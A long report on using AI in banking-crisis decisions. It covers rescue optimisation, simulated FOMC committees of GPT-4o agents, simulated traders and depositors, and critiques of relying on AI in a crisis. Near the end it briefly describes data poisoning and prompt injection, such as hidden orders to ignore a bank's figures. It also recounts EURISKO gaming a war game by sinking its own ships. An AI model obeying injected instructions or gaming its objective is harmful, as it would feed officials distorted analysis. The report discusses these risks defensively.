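When a bank fails, taxpayers lose

L = αW + LGD × J

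The first term is a fixed share α of the bank's assets. The second is the part of the government's investment that it can't recover. Because shareholders are last in line for repayment, Petrone and colleagues set LGD to 1, meaning the government loses its whole investment if the bank fails. A rescue therefore makes the bank less likely to fail but increases the loss if it does.

A simplified example shows how this produces a threshold. It covers one bank over one step. The bank has €100 billion of assets, €3 billion of capital and a 1% chance of failing in that step. With μ at zero and the volatility these figures imply, the formula gives the results below.

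| Government investment | Chance of failure | Expected loss if α = 0.01% | Expected loss if α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | €0.1 million | €1.0 million |
| €0.5 billion | 0.34% | €1.7 million | €2.0 million |
| €1.5 billion | 0.03% | €0.4 million | €0.4 million |

If failure would cost taxpayers only €10 million (the 0.01% column), the government should stay out, because it would risk €1.5 billion to avoid a small loss. At €100 million, the larger rescue is the best choice. The break-even point is about €41 million, or 0.04% of assets. The half-billion investment is the worst choice in both columns, because it risks public money without making the bank safe enough.

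The full problem also has to take account of later steps and other banks. If V(s) is the lowest expected loss from state s onwards, then

V(s) = min over actions { expected loss in this step + γ × expected V(next state) }

where γ makes later losses count slightly less. The calculation runs backwards. At the end of the crisis V is zero, so the program can work out the best action in the last step, then the one before it, and so on. With 35 banks there are about 34 billion combinations of failed and surviving banks, far too many to list. The program therefore examines a sample of states and learns an approximation of V from them. This is the part that the paper calls artificial intelligence, and it involves no language model.

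### The European threshold

Petrone and colleagues applied the model to 35 large European banks, using balance-sheet data from the end of 2014. They assumed a single government acting for all European taxpayers and a crisis of seven steps. At each step, the government could invest up to 3% of a bank's assets in any bank whose probability of default exceeded 0.9%. At the start, only Monte dei Paschi di Siena and Spain's BFA exceeded that threshold. Together they had about €436 billion of assets, so the largest possible rescue at the first step would have cost about €13 billion.

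When α exceeded about 0.079%, the best action switched from doing nothing to investing the maximum 3% of assets. For a bank with €200 billion of assets, that threshold is a loss to taxpayers of €158 million. A small error in α near this threshold could therefore reverse the advice. When the researchers halved every bank's capital, the threshold fell to about 0.05% and the best investment fell to 1.5% of assets. Rescue was also worth more when the crisis lasted longer or the banks owed one another more.

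In an invented network of ten banks, it was better for the government to invest in a well-connected bank than to invest the same amount in one at the edge. But if the government already owned shares in the outlying bank, the best action was to invest much more in it, because letting it fail would have wiped out the first investment. A bank that can work this out has less reason to be careful after its first rescue. The model doesn't capture this moral hazard. It holds the volatility of each bank's assets constant, so rescued banks never take more risk.

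The model has a bigger gap for a weekend like that of March 2023. Its banks fail from running out of capital or from random shocks, but depositors never withdraw their money, and the government can't lend or issue a guarantee. The researchers also had to reconstruct the exposures between banks from published totals because the actual figures are confidential. They describe their results as qualitative and say a professional calibration would need a central bank's data and resources.

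The value of α is also partly a political question. The estimated $20 billion loss on SVB was almost 10% of the bank's assets, more than 100 times the European threshold, but the law required the FDIC to recover the loss through a levy on other banks. If officials count only what taxpayers pay, α could be close to zero and the model might recommend against a rescue. If they count the levy as a public cost, the model would probably recommend one. The threshold for American banks could be different, but officials in any country would still have to decide who counts as a taxpayer.

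An assistant could run the model with several values of α and report where the advice changes. Someone would need to check the exposures and what each loss figure means, which might take an hour if experts had calibrated the model months before. Governments could also use the model to review past rescues, such as that of Royal Bank of Scotland, as Vito Latora, one of its developers, suggested to ZME Science. The British government paid £45.5 billion for its shares in the bank, and official estimates put the eventual cost to taxpayers at around £27 billion.

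### A guarantee as a worked choice

A guarantee needs a different calculation, and a very simple one can be useful. Suppose that guaranteeing all deposits at a failing bank costs $20 billion and that contagion would cost $200 billion. Let p be the probability of contagion without the guarantee, and let M be the cost that officials assign to moral hazard, in billions of dollars. Assume for now that the guarantee always prevents contagion.

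Without it, the expected loss is 200p. With it, the cost is 20 + M. The guarantee pays when

p > (20 + M) / 200

The threshold is 10% if M is zero and 20% if M is $20 billion. Suppose staff estimate p at 15%, which makes the expected loss from contagion $30 billion. The guarantee costs less than that if M is zero ($20 billion) but more if M is $20 billion ($40 billion). Better data on deposits can't settle the decision unless they move p below 10% or above 20%, because between those values the choice depends on M.

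| Input | What staff can estimate | What officials must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the guarantee | The shortfall in the bank's assets | Whether a levy on other banks is a public cost |
| Cost of contagion | Further failures and lost output | How to weigh lost jobs against public money |
| Probability of contagion | Withdrawals and similarities between banks | How much evidence to demand before acting |
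| Moral hazard | How much more risk banks take after rescues | How much a future crisis counts against this one |

The estimates are also weak. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 15% probability happen about 15% of the time, but testing that requires many comparable cases. The outcome of one weekend can't show whether 15% was a better estimate than 8% or 25%. The GAO's review of research on deposit protection supports a value of M above zero but doesn't establish what it should be on a particular Sunday.

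An assistant could vary all four inputs and show officials what they would have to believe for each option to be right. It should never choose a value for M itself. Leaving M out has the same effect as setting it to zero, and a busy reader may not notice. Checking the arithmetic takes ten minutes with a spreadsheet, but agreeing on M may take longer than the officials have. If so, they can at least ask whether any value they find reasonable would change the decision.

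### Arguing against the favoured option

By Sunday afternoon, officials usually have a favourite option, and junior staff may not want to contradict the Secretary. An assistant can produce objections without anyone having to put their name to them. This is a basic form of machine-generated deliberation, in which AI systems produce arguments and weigh options before people discuss them, or instead of people doing so. Simulated committees are a more elaborate form.

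An objection is most useful when it changes a number in the calculation. For SVB, an assistant might have objected that another bank could fail even if the government protected all depositors. If the guarantee has only an 80% chance of stopping contagion, it prevents an expected loss of 160p. The threshold then rises from 10% to 12.5% with M at zero, and from 20% to 25% with M at 20. At an estimate of 15%, this objection alone would not change the choice in either case. The objection that rescuing these depositors will encourage others to take risks raises M, which could change the choice.

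The case for using assistants this way rests mostly on argument. In METR's November tests, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). These tasks are far from banking, but the results suggest that people should decide which objections matter. A person must check that each objection is factually correct and ask whether it would change the choice. At five minutes each, ten objections would take 50 minutes, which is probably worthwhile for a $20 billion decision if it happens before the officials have told other agencies what they intend to do.

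### Preparing the announcement

Once officials have decided, an assistant can draft the public statement, answers to likely questions and shorter versions for each agency. It can also compare the draft with the signed decision and list every difference. Even small errors can be dangerous, since shortening "all depositors at both banks" to "all depositors" seems to extend the promise to the whole country.

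An assistant might also help staff predict how markets will react to an announcement. BIS reports that retraining models on central bank texts made them better at forecasting market reactions to monetary policy announcements, which are frequent and follow a familiar pattern. The reaction to an unfamiliar announcement, such as SVB's on 8 March, is much harder to predict.

The lawyers, the press office and each agency involved must approve the exact wording of the statement. Reading one page takes a few minutes, but getting several agencies to agree on it could easily take an hour or two. If a buyer for the bank appears at 5 p.m. and the announcement is due at 6:30, the memo, the estimates and the statement all have to change. An assistant could redraft them within minutes, but the people approving them would then have less than an hour and a half to read and agree on all three.

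## Can a simulated committee or market preview a decision?

Officials who have chosen an option still have to guess how others will respond. Colleagues may vote against it, investors may misread the announcement, and depositors may keep withdrawing money. Researchers have begun to simulate all three groups with LLM agents, copies of a language model that each play one person under fixed rules. A simulated committee can come close to real interest-rate decisions in ordinary times, but discussion among the agents adds almost nothing to its accuracy, and the committee often misjudges the size of emergency moves. The evidence comes from researchers' experiments, and no known test has applied such a simulation to a decision to rescue a bank.

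### Twelve copies of GPT-4o

The most detailed example, *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), simulates the committee that sets US interest rates, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to create an agent for each of its 12 voting members. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) had already simulated FOMC meetings in five stages. Most economic models predict a rate from the data and leave out who persuades whom. Kazinnik and Sinclair told an ECB conference that they wanted to capture this persuasion.

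Before each meeting, a program collects economic statistics, the committee's last statement, regional reports and recent news, and gives them to every agent. Each agent also receives a persona with the real member's biography, past leanings, typical concerns and recent speeches. The persona for Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, describes him as a long-standing opponent of inflation who still sees a case for lower rates.

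Each agent then recommends an interest rate and gives its confidence as a percentage. The program converts this confidence, c, into a spread around the recommended rate:

σ = 25 × (1 − c) / c

The spread is measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. An agent with 50% confidence gets a spread of 25 basis points, and one with 80% confidence gets about 6. When an agent receives an argument for a different rate, the program moves the agent's preferred rate towards it, and moves it further if the agent's spread is wide. Suppose both agents start at 3.50% and receive an argument for 3.75%, and the program gives that argument a spread of 25 basis points too. The agent with 50% confidence moves halfway, to 3.625%, while the one with 80% confidence moves by only about 1.5 basis points. In the runs for April 2026, all 12 agents reported average confidence of between 80% and 85%,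 so their arguments may have had little effect on one another's preferred rates.

The simulated chair opens the meeting by naming the main tension, such as high inflation alongside a weakening job market, without revealing a preferred rate. In the first round the agents discuss the economy, junior members first, and nobody mentions a rate. The chair sums up where they agree and disagree. In the second round each agent states the rate it now favours. The chair then proposes a rate, the others signal whether they would support it, and the chair can revise it before the vote if too many object. The proposal passes if fewer than half dissent. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of its members' preferred rates.

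Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent so that the agents dissent about as often as real members, in roughly 4% to 8% of votes. The level of agreement at a normal meeting therefore partly results from that setting.

To measure what discussion contributes, they also built a benchmark that leaves it out. The benchmark starts from the same 12 opinions and proposes the median, and each member accepts any proposal close enough to their own view. If the proposal passes, the benchmark blends it with the committee's median in fixed proportions. It repeats the vote 10,000 times with random variations and takes the median result.

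### Accuracy over 218 meetings

A backtest checks a model against past events using only the information available at the time. Kazinnik and Sinclair ran one on the 218 FOMC meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. Before each meeting, they reset the simulation to the actual interest rate, previous statement and membership, so that mistakes did not carry over from one meeting to the next. They compared the results with the benchmark and two simple forecasts. One assumes the rate will not change, and the other, a Taylor rule, calculates a rate from inflation and the state of the economy.

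| Forecast | Average error, all meetings (basis points) | Within 25 basis points | Average error at the 74 meetings where the rate changed (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with discussion | 8.3 | 94.5% | 12.8 |
| Benchmark without discussion | 7.5 | 91.7% | 13.6 |
| No change | 12.6 | 88.1% | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 29.4% | 35.0 |

Always predicting no change would score 88.1%, which makes the simulation's 94.5% less impressive. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged at 144 of the 218 meetings. At the other 74, the simulation did much better than that simple forecast. It got the direction right 92% of the time, and its error was about a third of the simple forecast's.

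Most of this accuracy comes from the agents' separate opinions. The benchmark was slightly more accurate over all meetings and slightly less accurate when the rate changed. When Kazinnik and Sinclair also removed the discussion and just combined the opinions, the average error was 8.0 basis points, against 8.3 with discussion. Discussion did make the agents agree more. In a sample of 60 meetings, leaving out the chair's opening or the round on the economy raised dissent by about 40%, with no clear effect on accuracy.

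The near-consensus that the 12 simulated experts reached through debate had no value as a forecast here, probably because the agents ran on the same model, read the same data and had no new facts to exchange. An official could easily mistake such a consensus for extra evidence. For a crisis memo, it may be better to ask several agents for separate opinions and show where they disagree, which would also be quicker.

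The measured value of discussion has changed between versions of the project. In an October 2025 draft, Kazinnik and Sinclair reported that debate pushed a simulated meeting about 5 basis points towards higher rates. *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (Holm-Hadulla, 2026) reports that the average error in March 2026 was 9.1 basis points, 29% lower than the benchmark's. These figures imply a benchmark error of about 12.8 basis points, which had fallen to 7.5 by July. Discussion therefore lost its advantage mainly because the benchmark improved.

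### When the Federal Reserve moved by more than usual

The largest errors came mostly at meetings with unusually big changes. The table shows six of them, with the simulated change measured from the actual rate before the meeting.

| Meeting | Rate before | Actual change (basis points) | Simulated change (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2008 | 4.25% | −75 | −35 |
| 18 March 2008 | 3.00% | −75 | −40 |
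| 29 October 2008 | 1.50% | −50 | −100 |
| 15 March 2020 | 1.125% | −100 | −34.5 |
| 21 September 2022 | 2.375% | +75 | +22.5 |
| 18 September 2024 | 5.375% | −50 | −4.5 |

The simulation's largest error was for the emergency meeting of 15 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The Federal Reserve cut its rate to 0.125%, the middle of its new range, while the simulation predicted 0.78%. The simulation made only about a third of the real cut, although Kazinnik and Sinclair write that it cut deeply but not deeply enough. They also write that it raised rates by 0.5 percentage points at the 2022 meetings where the real rise was 0.75 points, but their figures for the four such meetings with the largest errors imply rises of only 0.225 to 0.375 points.

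October 2008 was an exception to the simulation's pattern of understating big moves. Six weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the simulation produced a rate cut of a full percentage point, twice as large as the Federal Reserve's. An official who scaled up the simulation's answer to correct for the usual understatement would have made the error worse.

### Did the model remember the answers?

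GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it probably included accounts of most of the decisions in the backtest. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked the model to state each decision from memory, with no economic data, it was right for 97.2% of meetings.

They give two reasons for thinking the simulation did not rely on this memory. The average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before the cutoff and 9.1 for the 22 after it, a difference small enough to be chance. Also, nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome the model could recall, including the one in March 2020. A model that copied from memory should have done well on those decisions.

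The large errors are good evidence that the model did not simply copy from memory, but memory could still have influenced the results in less obvious ways. For example, the model may have cut rates too far in October 2008 because its training data showed that they were near zero by the end of that year.

The simulation's lead over the simplest forecast disappears on the 22 later meetings, the only ones that the model could not have read about. Over those meetings, the Federal Reserve lowered its rate by 1.75 percentage points in total and never raised it, so predicting no change every time would have given an average error of 8.0 basis points, slightly better than the simulation's 9.1. With only 22 meetings, this result could be chance.

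Forecasts recorded before a decision are the cleanest test, but few exist. In April 2026 the simulation predicted a cut for that month's meeting and a rise for June, but the Federal Reserve held its rate both times. A corrected version gets both right, but the researchers already knew the outcomes when they ran it. Their paper, dated 12 July, also lists a forecast of 3.583% for the late-July meeting. The committee kept its range at 3.5% to 3.75%, with three members voting for a rise, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Divided FOMC holds rates steady* (2026). That counts as a success, but another experiment in the same paper used data from early July and put the rate at 3.81% for the same meeting, which would have been a rise by the paper's own rule. Kazinnik and Sinclair attribute differences between such runs to the data, which showed higher inflation by July.

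The simulation was worse at predicting who would object. In its runs for 2026, the agents playing Neel Kashkari and Christopher Waller dissented most often, in favour of cuts. The agent playing Lisa Cook also leaned towards lower rates. The real Kashkari dissented in July in favour of a rise, and Cook did the same in October, as MundoNow's *Fed Holds Interest Rates Steady at 3.75%-4%; Two Officials Back Hike* (2026) reported. Inflation had turned out higher than in the main scenario, so the personas were not the only cause of the error. But a chair who used the simulation to find out which colleagues needed persuading would have prepared the wrong arguments.

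### A public demand with no economic news

Kazinnik and Sinclair also tested political pressure by having the President demand a cut of one percentage point at the July 2026 meeting. When only the chair knew of the demand and proposed exactly the rate the President wanted, at least 10 of the other 11 members voted against it. The proposal failed and the committee's median applied, so the result was 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without pressure.

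When every member knew about the demand, the committee's rate fell by a further 9.7 basis points, about a tenth of what the President had asked for. The message contained no economic information. A public demand for a rise of the same size raised the rate by 11.5 basis points, and two other wordings of the demand for a cut had effects similar to the first. The result depends on the set-up, though. When the researchers did not alter the chair's proposal, the public demand moved the rate by only 2.6 basis points.

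Nobody knows whether real committee members would move by a tenth. Kazinnik and Sinclair compare their result with President Nixon's pressure on the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, before the 1972 election, but one episode can't confirm the size of the effect. The experiment is more useful as a warning about the agents. News coverage during a bank run is full of demands from depositors and investors, and an agent may give way a little even to demands that contain no facts. Staff can check this by running the simulation with and without the coverage.

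The choice of agents had a much larger effect than the pressure. In a scenario with rising unemployment and persistent inflation, the simulated committee of 2026 cut its rate by 66 basis points by the end of the year. The researchers then replaced four of the 12 members with past policymakers who worried more about inflation, and the committee raised the rate by 43 basis points. With four who worried more about jobs, it cut the rate by 124 basis points. If staff had simulated the FDIC's board in March 2023, the person who wrote the personas could have unintentionally decided the simulation's outcome.

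### From interest rates to rescues

Interest-rate decisions suit backtesting because the committee meets about eight times a year, each decision is a number, and the previous number is usually a good guess. A rescue has no previous number and few comparable cases. The backtest therefore gives some reason to trust a simulation on the direction of a familiar kind of decision, but very little on whether to guarantee all deposits at a failed bank.

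Fédéric Holm-Hadulla, an ECB economist giving his own views and not the bank's, criticized the March 2026 version, noting that its accuracy was "much lower" in an unconditional test. The main backtest is conditional: the researchers correct the starting point before every meeting. Officials in a crisis make one decision after another within hours, and a simulation looking several steps ahead would have to build on its own earlier answers.

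Holm-Hadulla also objected that the simulation treats a decision as a single number. If members only disagree about how high a rate should be, the median position beats any other in a majority vote. But central banks also choose what to announce, what to promise about the future and whether to buy assets. Once a decision has several parts, there may be no position that beats all the others.

Suppose three officials vote on how to handle a failed bank. The first ranks a sale above a guarantee and a guarantee above the ordinary rules. The second ranks a guarantee first, the ordinary rules second and a sale third. The third ranks the ordinary rules first, a sale second and a guarantee third. In votes between two options, the sale beats the guarantee, the guarantee beats the ordinary rules, and the ordinary rules beat the sale, each by two to one. The winner depends on the order of the votes,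 so a program that looks for the median would not find one. The decisions of March 2023 did not even follow majority rule, because two boards and the Treasury Secretary all had to agree.

His other criticism was that all the agents receive the same information and differ only in their personas. Over the SVB weekend, each agency knew different things. This also limits the negative result about discussion, because the FOMC simulation did not test whether agents with different facts might become more accurate by talking.

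### Simulated traders at ECB press conferences

A central bank can't see how markets react to a statement before publishing it. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) tried to estimate this reaction with simulated traders. Collodel works at the Central Bank of Malta, but the paper does not represent the bank's views.

Collodel had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash create 30 fictional traders for each of 293 ECB press conferences from June 1998 to March 2026. The traders had different attitudes to risk, styles of analysis and biases, such as overconfidence or a tendency to follow the crowd. Each read the transcript and forecast three-month, two-year and ten-year interest rates. They did not trade with one another. Collodel measured how widely their forecasts differed and compared this with how much real market rates moved the following day. The market data begin in 2005, or in 2011 for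 the ten-year rate, so the comparison covers fewer conferences than the simulation.

Collodel used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the conferences in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.53 for the two-year rate, 0.46 for the ten-year rate and 0.38 for the three-month rate. Simpler text measures, such as readability or the number of cautious words, reached 0.23 at most. The result also held for conferences from January 2025 onwards, which the model could not have been trained on. Most simulations offer a weaker comparison with human behaviour, because this one uses what investors did with their money.

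The simulation was less good at predicting the size of the movements, which it overstated on average, most of all for the ten-year rate. When Collodel also told the traders how much rates had moved around the previous three conferences, the average error fell by 19% for the two-year rate and 41% for the ten-year rate, but the ranking of conferences did not improve. A single run was unreliable, so Collodel averaged ten.

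A press office might use such a tool to compare two drafts of an announcement. Collodel proposes this but tested only statements the ECB had already made. The transcripts also included journalists' questions and the answers, which do not exist while staff are drafting. And the tool measures disagreement, which is not always the danger. After SVB's announcement on 8 March, for example, the risk was that depositors would all draw the same conclusion.

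### Simulated depositors

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Ruaño and Rajan, 2026) instead simulates depositors, linked through a social network, to model the events of March 2023. In the simulation the run spread from SVB to First Republic, which failed after withdrawals of 40%, while another regional bank lost 6% and survived.

Ruaño and Rajan compared these results with two standard theories of bank runs. With their settings for SVB, Diamond and Dybvig's theory predicts that either 24% or 100% of deposits leave, while Morris and Shin's predicts more than 99%. The simulated withdrawals fell in between, which Ruaño and Rajan consider closer to the real events. But they had set a parameter that weakened the spread of fear to safer banks, so the regional bank's survival was partly assumed. They also knew how the real crisis had ended. Their work shows that LLM agents can reproduce a known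 run, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated an invented bank with 15 agents as depositors over 12 rounds. In each round, every agent stated its probability of withdrawing, and the program used that probability to decide at random whether the agent withdrew. The agents knew their own position and the bank's finances from the previous round, but they could not communicate. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash first and then sold assets at a discount.

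The bank could have survived if enough depositors had stayed. It failed in 27 of 35 simulations, or 77%, although nobody had told the agents to start a run. Fu and colleagues then let depositors form a coalition whose members promised to leave their money in the bank for a time, and the program enforced the promises. The failure rate fell to 26%. Paying depositors to stay reduced it less, to 46%. Fu and colleagues explain that the bank offered few such payments because promising them added to its debts.

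Early promises seemed to matter most, because other agents took them as a sign that the bank would survive. Officials could not easily copy this arrangement, since real depositors can ignore a promise and move their money by phone. The experiments did not include a government guarantee or a central bank loan, the measures officials chose in March 2023.

Because Fu and colleagues chose the bank's finances so that it could survive but could also easily fail, the 77% failure rate doesn't measure how often real banks fail. No people took part, so there is no human failure rate to compare it with. Fu and colleagues also state that their results are not forecasts of real crises.

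The results also varied greatly between models. Without a coalition, the bank failed in all five runs with Claude Sonnet and survived all five with DeepSeek. Staff who had tried only one of these models would have been almost certain of the outcome, but their prediction would have depended on which model they used.

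## Why is a crisis harder for AI than ordinary policy?

AI systems learn best from many similar cases with known outcomes. Financial crises are rare and differ from one another, and people change their behaviour when officials intervene. Officials may also have to work out their goals during the crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that AI will do well at routine supervision but could mislead officials in a crisis because of these four problems.

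Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, revised the paper in 2024. They rely on history and economic theory and ran no experiment. Their definition of AI covers any program that pursues a goal on its own, including trading algorithms, so some of their argument applies only loosely to an assistant that drafts memos.

### Few crises, and no two alike

According to a database that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in about one year out of 43. Pooling all 38 members over 43 years would give only about 38 crisis years, many of them from the 2008 global crisis. An AI for crisis policy can therefore be tested on far fewer cases than a card company's fraud detector, which can be tested on millions of payments.

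The rarity of crises also makes warnings unreliable. Suppose a system detects 90% of crises and raises a false alarm in only 10% of quiet years. Over 430 years, a country would have about ten crises and 420 quiet years. The system would give nine correct warnings and 42 false ones, so fewer than one in five would be right. If officials restricted lending after every warning, they would do a lot of harm in years when no crisis was coming.

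In a typical crisis, banks or investors have borrowed heavily, something shakes confidence, and everyone wants cash while nobody can tell who is safe. But the details depend on the institutions, laws and politics of the time. In 2008 many banks held mortgage investments that would never repay in full, whereas SVB's bonds were safe from default but lost value because interest rates rose. Danielsson and Uthemann think crises almost inevitably surprise the authorities, who would have tried to prevent any they could foresee.

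### Behaviour that changes in response to policy

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. Robert Lucas made a related criticism of economic models in 1976. Older data had shown that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. But when governments tried to exploit this pattern, workers and firms expected more inflation and adjusted wages and prices, so inflation rose without lowering unemployment.

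A model might learn from past runs how quickly large depositors leave a weak bank, but that behavior can change after the authorities intervene. In March 2023, officials protected all depositors at SVB and Signature. A company treasurer with $5 million in a weak bank may now wait longer to withdraw it, or may leave faster after concluding that the bank is too small to get the same protection. Economists call this endogenous risk, meaning risk that arises from how market participants react to one another and to the authorities.

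A model can learn some of these reactions if its training data include similar policy changes. Danielsson and Uthemann accept this and expect AI to do much better than older statistical models where such examples exist. But if no authority has tried a measure before, the model has no reactions to learn from.

### Objectives that officials settle during the crisis

Routine supervision follows a rulebook that rarely changes while someone is making a decision. In a severe crisis, governments may change the rules, as Switzerland did with emergency legislation when Credit Suisse collapsed. Danielsson and Uthemann also cite the legal scholar Katharina Pistor, who found that politicians and courts tend to accept suspending a law that blocks the most effective response.

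It is therefore hard to tell a system in advance what to aim for. In the 1980s, a program called EURISKO won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of its fleet could manoeuvre. A human admiral would not need to be told not to do that. In March 2023, the least-cost rule would have misled an optimising program in a similar way.

VoxEU's *artificial intelligence and financial stability* adds the political objection that ending a crisis usually moves wealth from some people to others, and only elected leaders have the legitimacy to do that or to change the law. More data or a better model would not remove this objection. The objection applies less to an assistant that only analyses the options, as long as officials can see which objective each recommendation serves.

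### Six criteria for using AI

Danielsson and Uthemann turn these problems into six criteria and rate tasks against them. Here are their ratings for fraud control, the failure of a small bank and a global crisis.

| Criterion | Fraud control | Small bank failure | Global crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Limited | Very rare or unavailable |
| Mutability: how far can the rules change? | Very little | Partly | Fully |
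| Objectives: are they clear? | Clear | Clear | Complex and conflicting |
| Authority: who decides? | One body | Mostly one body | Several bodies, in several countries |
| Responsibility: can anyone assign it? | Mostly | Mostly | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences of mistakes | Small | Moderate | Very severe |

AI is fairly well suited to handling the failure of a small bank, because the least-cost rule sets one clear objective. SVB was a much harder case. Danielsson and Uthemann rate the failure of a large bank separately, and describe it as having scarce data, complex objectives, several authorities and severe consequences.

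The ratings in the table are the researchers' own judgement, and some of the criteria describe why a crisis is hard for anyone. In March 2023, for example, several agencies had to reach agreement, with or without a computer's help. The table also rates whole jobs rather than the many smaller tasks in a crisis weekend. Checking which signatures a statute requires has a clear objective and a text to check against, unlike choosing whom to rescue. The argument is therefore strongest against relying on AI for the final recommendation or for forecasts of how people will react.

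### Trust earned in calm times

In banking, wrong-way risk means that an exposure grows as it becomes more dangerous. For example, a customer may owe a bank most when that customer is closest to default. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, applies the idea to AI. Officials come to trust a system because it handles simple, frequent tasks well, and then give it harder ones. They may depend on it most in a crisis, when its training is least relevant.

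Suppose an office uses an assistant to extract 200 figures a week from bank reports. In normal times 1% of the figures are wrong, so staff check only one in ten. During a run, banks send unfamiliar and contradictory reports, and the error rate rises to 10%. The usual check would catch about two of the 20 errors, and the other 18 could reach the options memo.

These error rates are invented, but there is some evidence that a good record in calm times is a poor guide to performance in a crisis. *LGB+* (2026) compared a range of models for forecasting US inflation, output, unemployment and other economic variables. Most of those that did well before Covid struggled afterwards, and vice versa. An office that chose its model on the record up to 2019 could easily have picked the wrong one. But the test covered ordinary economic forecasts up to a year ahead, so it is only indirect evidence about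 advice during a bank run.

The LSE's Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns of a similar weakness in the dashboards that authorities use to monitor the financial system. The dashboards reflect past performance and practices, so they may miss risks that AI has created, for example in how banks manage their cash.

### When the authority uses the banks' models

In a monoculture, many institutions rely on the same few models and so share their errors. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects a monoculture in finance because only a handful of companies can afford to build the most capable models. Banks also buy their data from the same few vendors. If their systems all detect the same danger at once, the banks may all sell and push prices down further than the news justifies.

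The authorities generally can't build models of this quality either, so they have to rent the ones the banks use or run less capable open models trained on much the same data. Danielsson mentions the Bank of Korea as an exception because it has its own platform with a domestic model.

An authority is supposed to find weaknesses that no single bank can see. If it uses the same model as the banks, it may miss what they missed, and then take their matching reports as evidence that all is well.

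Agreement among banks that use the same AI model can be misleading. Suppose each of five banks uses a model that has a 10% chance of missing a certain weakness. If the models' errors are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000, so five clean reports are strong evidence that the weakness is absent. If all five banks use the same model and it makes the same error each time, the chance is still 10%. Five clean reports then provide no more evidence than one, even if an authority using the same model adds a sixth.

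Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Fu and colleagues' depositor simulations gave opposite results with models from two companies. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities avoid the systems their banks use and consult several vendors on important questions. They admit that this creates a new problem when the answers conflict. In a crisis, someone would have only hours to find out why.

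Authorities would also need to know how similar the banks' models are. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) concludes from an economic model that the danger comes from how similar trading algorithms are, not how many there are. Limiting the size of the algorithmic sector might backfire if it pushed the surviving firms onto one platform. The paper instead proposes measuring how closely funds' investments or forecasting errors move together.

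Current stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a recession or market crash, do not check what would happen if many AI models failed together. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) suggests adding such a test, together with an index of monoculture. Both proposals come from theoretical models, which do not show how close finance is to a monoculture now.

### False reports and planted data

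Models also depend on the information people give them. Danielsson recalls a fraud in 1814, when a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover and falsely reported that Napoleon was dead. Prices on the London market rose until people discovered the hoax. Today a fake video of a bank's chief executive could reach depositors in seconds, and they may withdraw their money before anyone can check the video.

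An assistant that monitors the news might find the same claim in a hundred places and treat it as well confirmed, even if every copy came from one fake. Staff should trace the claim to its origin and phone the bank. Even the bank's answer may be out of date within hours, as SVB's was.

A rumour that a bank is failing is dangerous even when officials know it is false, because it will come true if enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money. Officials therefore need to know how many depositors believe a rumour as well as whether it is accurate.

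Attackers can also target the assistant directly. In data poisoning, they tamper with the material a model learns from. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in a document or web page that the assistant will read, such as an order to ignore figures from a particular bank. Danielsson says no comprehensive defence exists against such attacks. An assistant would probably be more exposed during a run, when staff give it emails, news and filings from many outside sources and have little time to inspect them.

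A hostile government could also wait for a crisis before spreading a fake report. Anyone can see signs of stress in borrowing costs, market volatility and banks' use of central bank loans. The authorities might correct a fake report within an hour in calm conditions, but a correction could take longer in a crisis because the people who would make it are already in emergency meetings.

### Would people do better?

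People have just as few crises to learn from. If crises occur at random in one year out of 43, an official who spends 20 years in senior posts has about a 37% chance of facing one in their own country. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that people struggle with crises for the same reasons as AI, and that AI could therefore help most in crises.

Danielsson and Uthemann still think a group of people has an advantage over AI. Ministers, central bankers, judges and private bankers bring different experience, can share confidential information, and may find a solution by analogy with another field. In 1992, for example, Sweden's central bank developed the method of splitting a failing bank into a good bank and a bad bank, with the bad bank taking over the poor loans. Such examples show that people can be inventive under pressure, but Danielsson and Uthemann chose them knowing that they had worked.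 No one has compared crisis groups that had an AI assistant with groups that did not.

The scarcity argument also applies less to language models than to systems trained only on market data, which can learn almost nothing about rescues if their data contain none. A language model can also draw on histories of earlier panics, court rulings, inquiry reports and economic theory. It might find the Swedish method in the literature and explain which of its conditions are missing today. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves include records of past crises among the texts authorities could use for training.

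Danielsson argues that AI has no inherent advantage, even with all the literature and data. He points out that risks build up over years, politicians are reluctant to act early, and crises start where nobody is looking. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will eliminate crises, but they don't show that an assistant would be useless to officials once a crisis has begun.

Written history has limits too, though, because historians know how each crisis ended and nobody can record what would have happened under the options that officials rejected. Training on accounts of a crisis may not be enough either. The simulated interest-rate committee cut rates by only a third as much as the real one did in March 2020, although its underlying model could recall the outcome.

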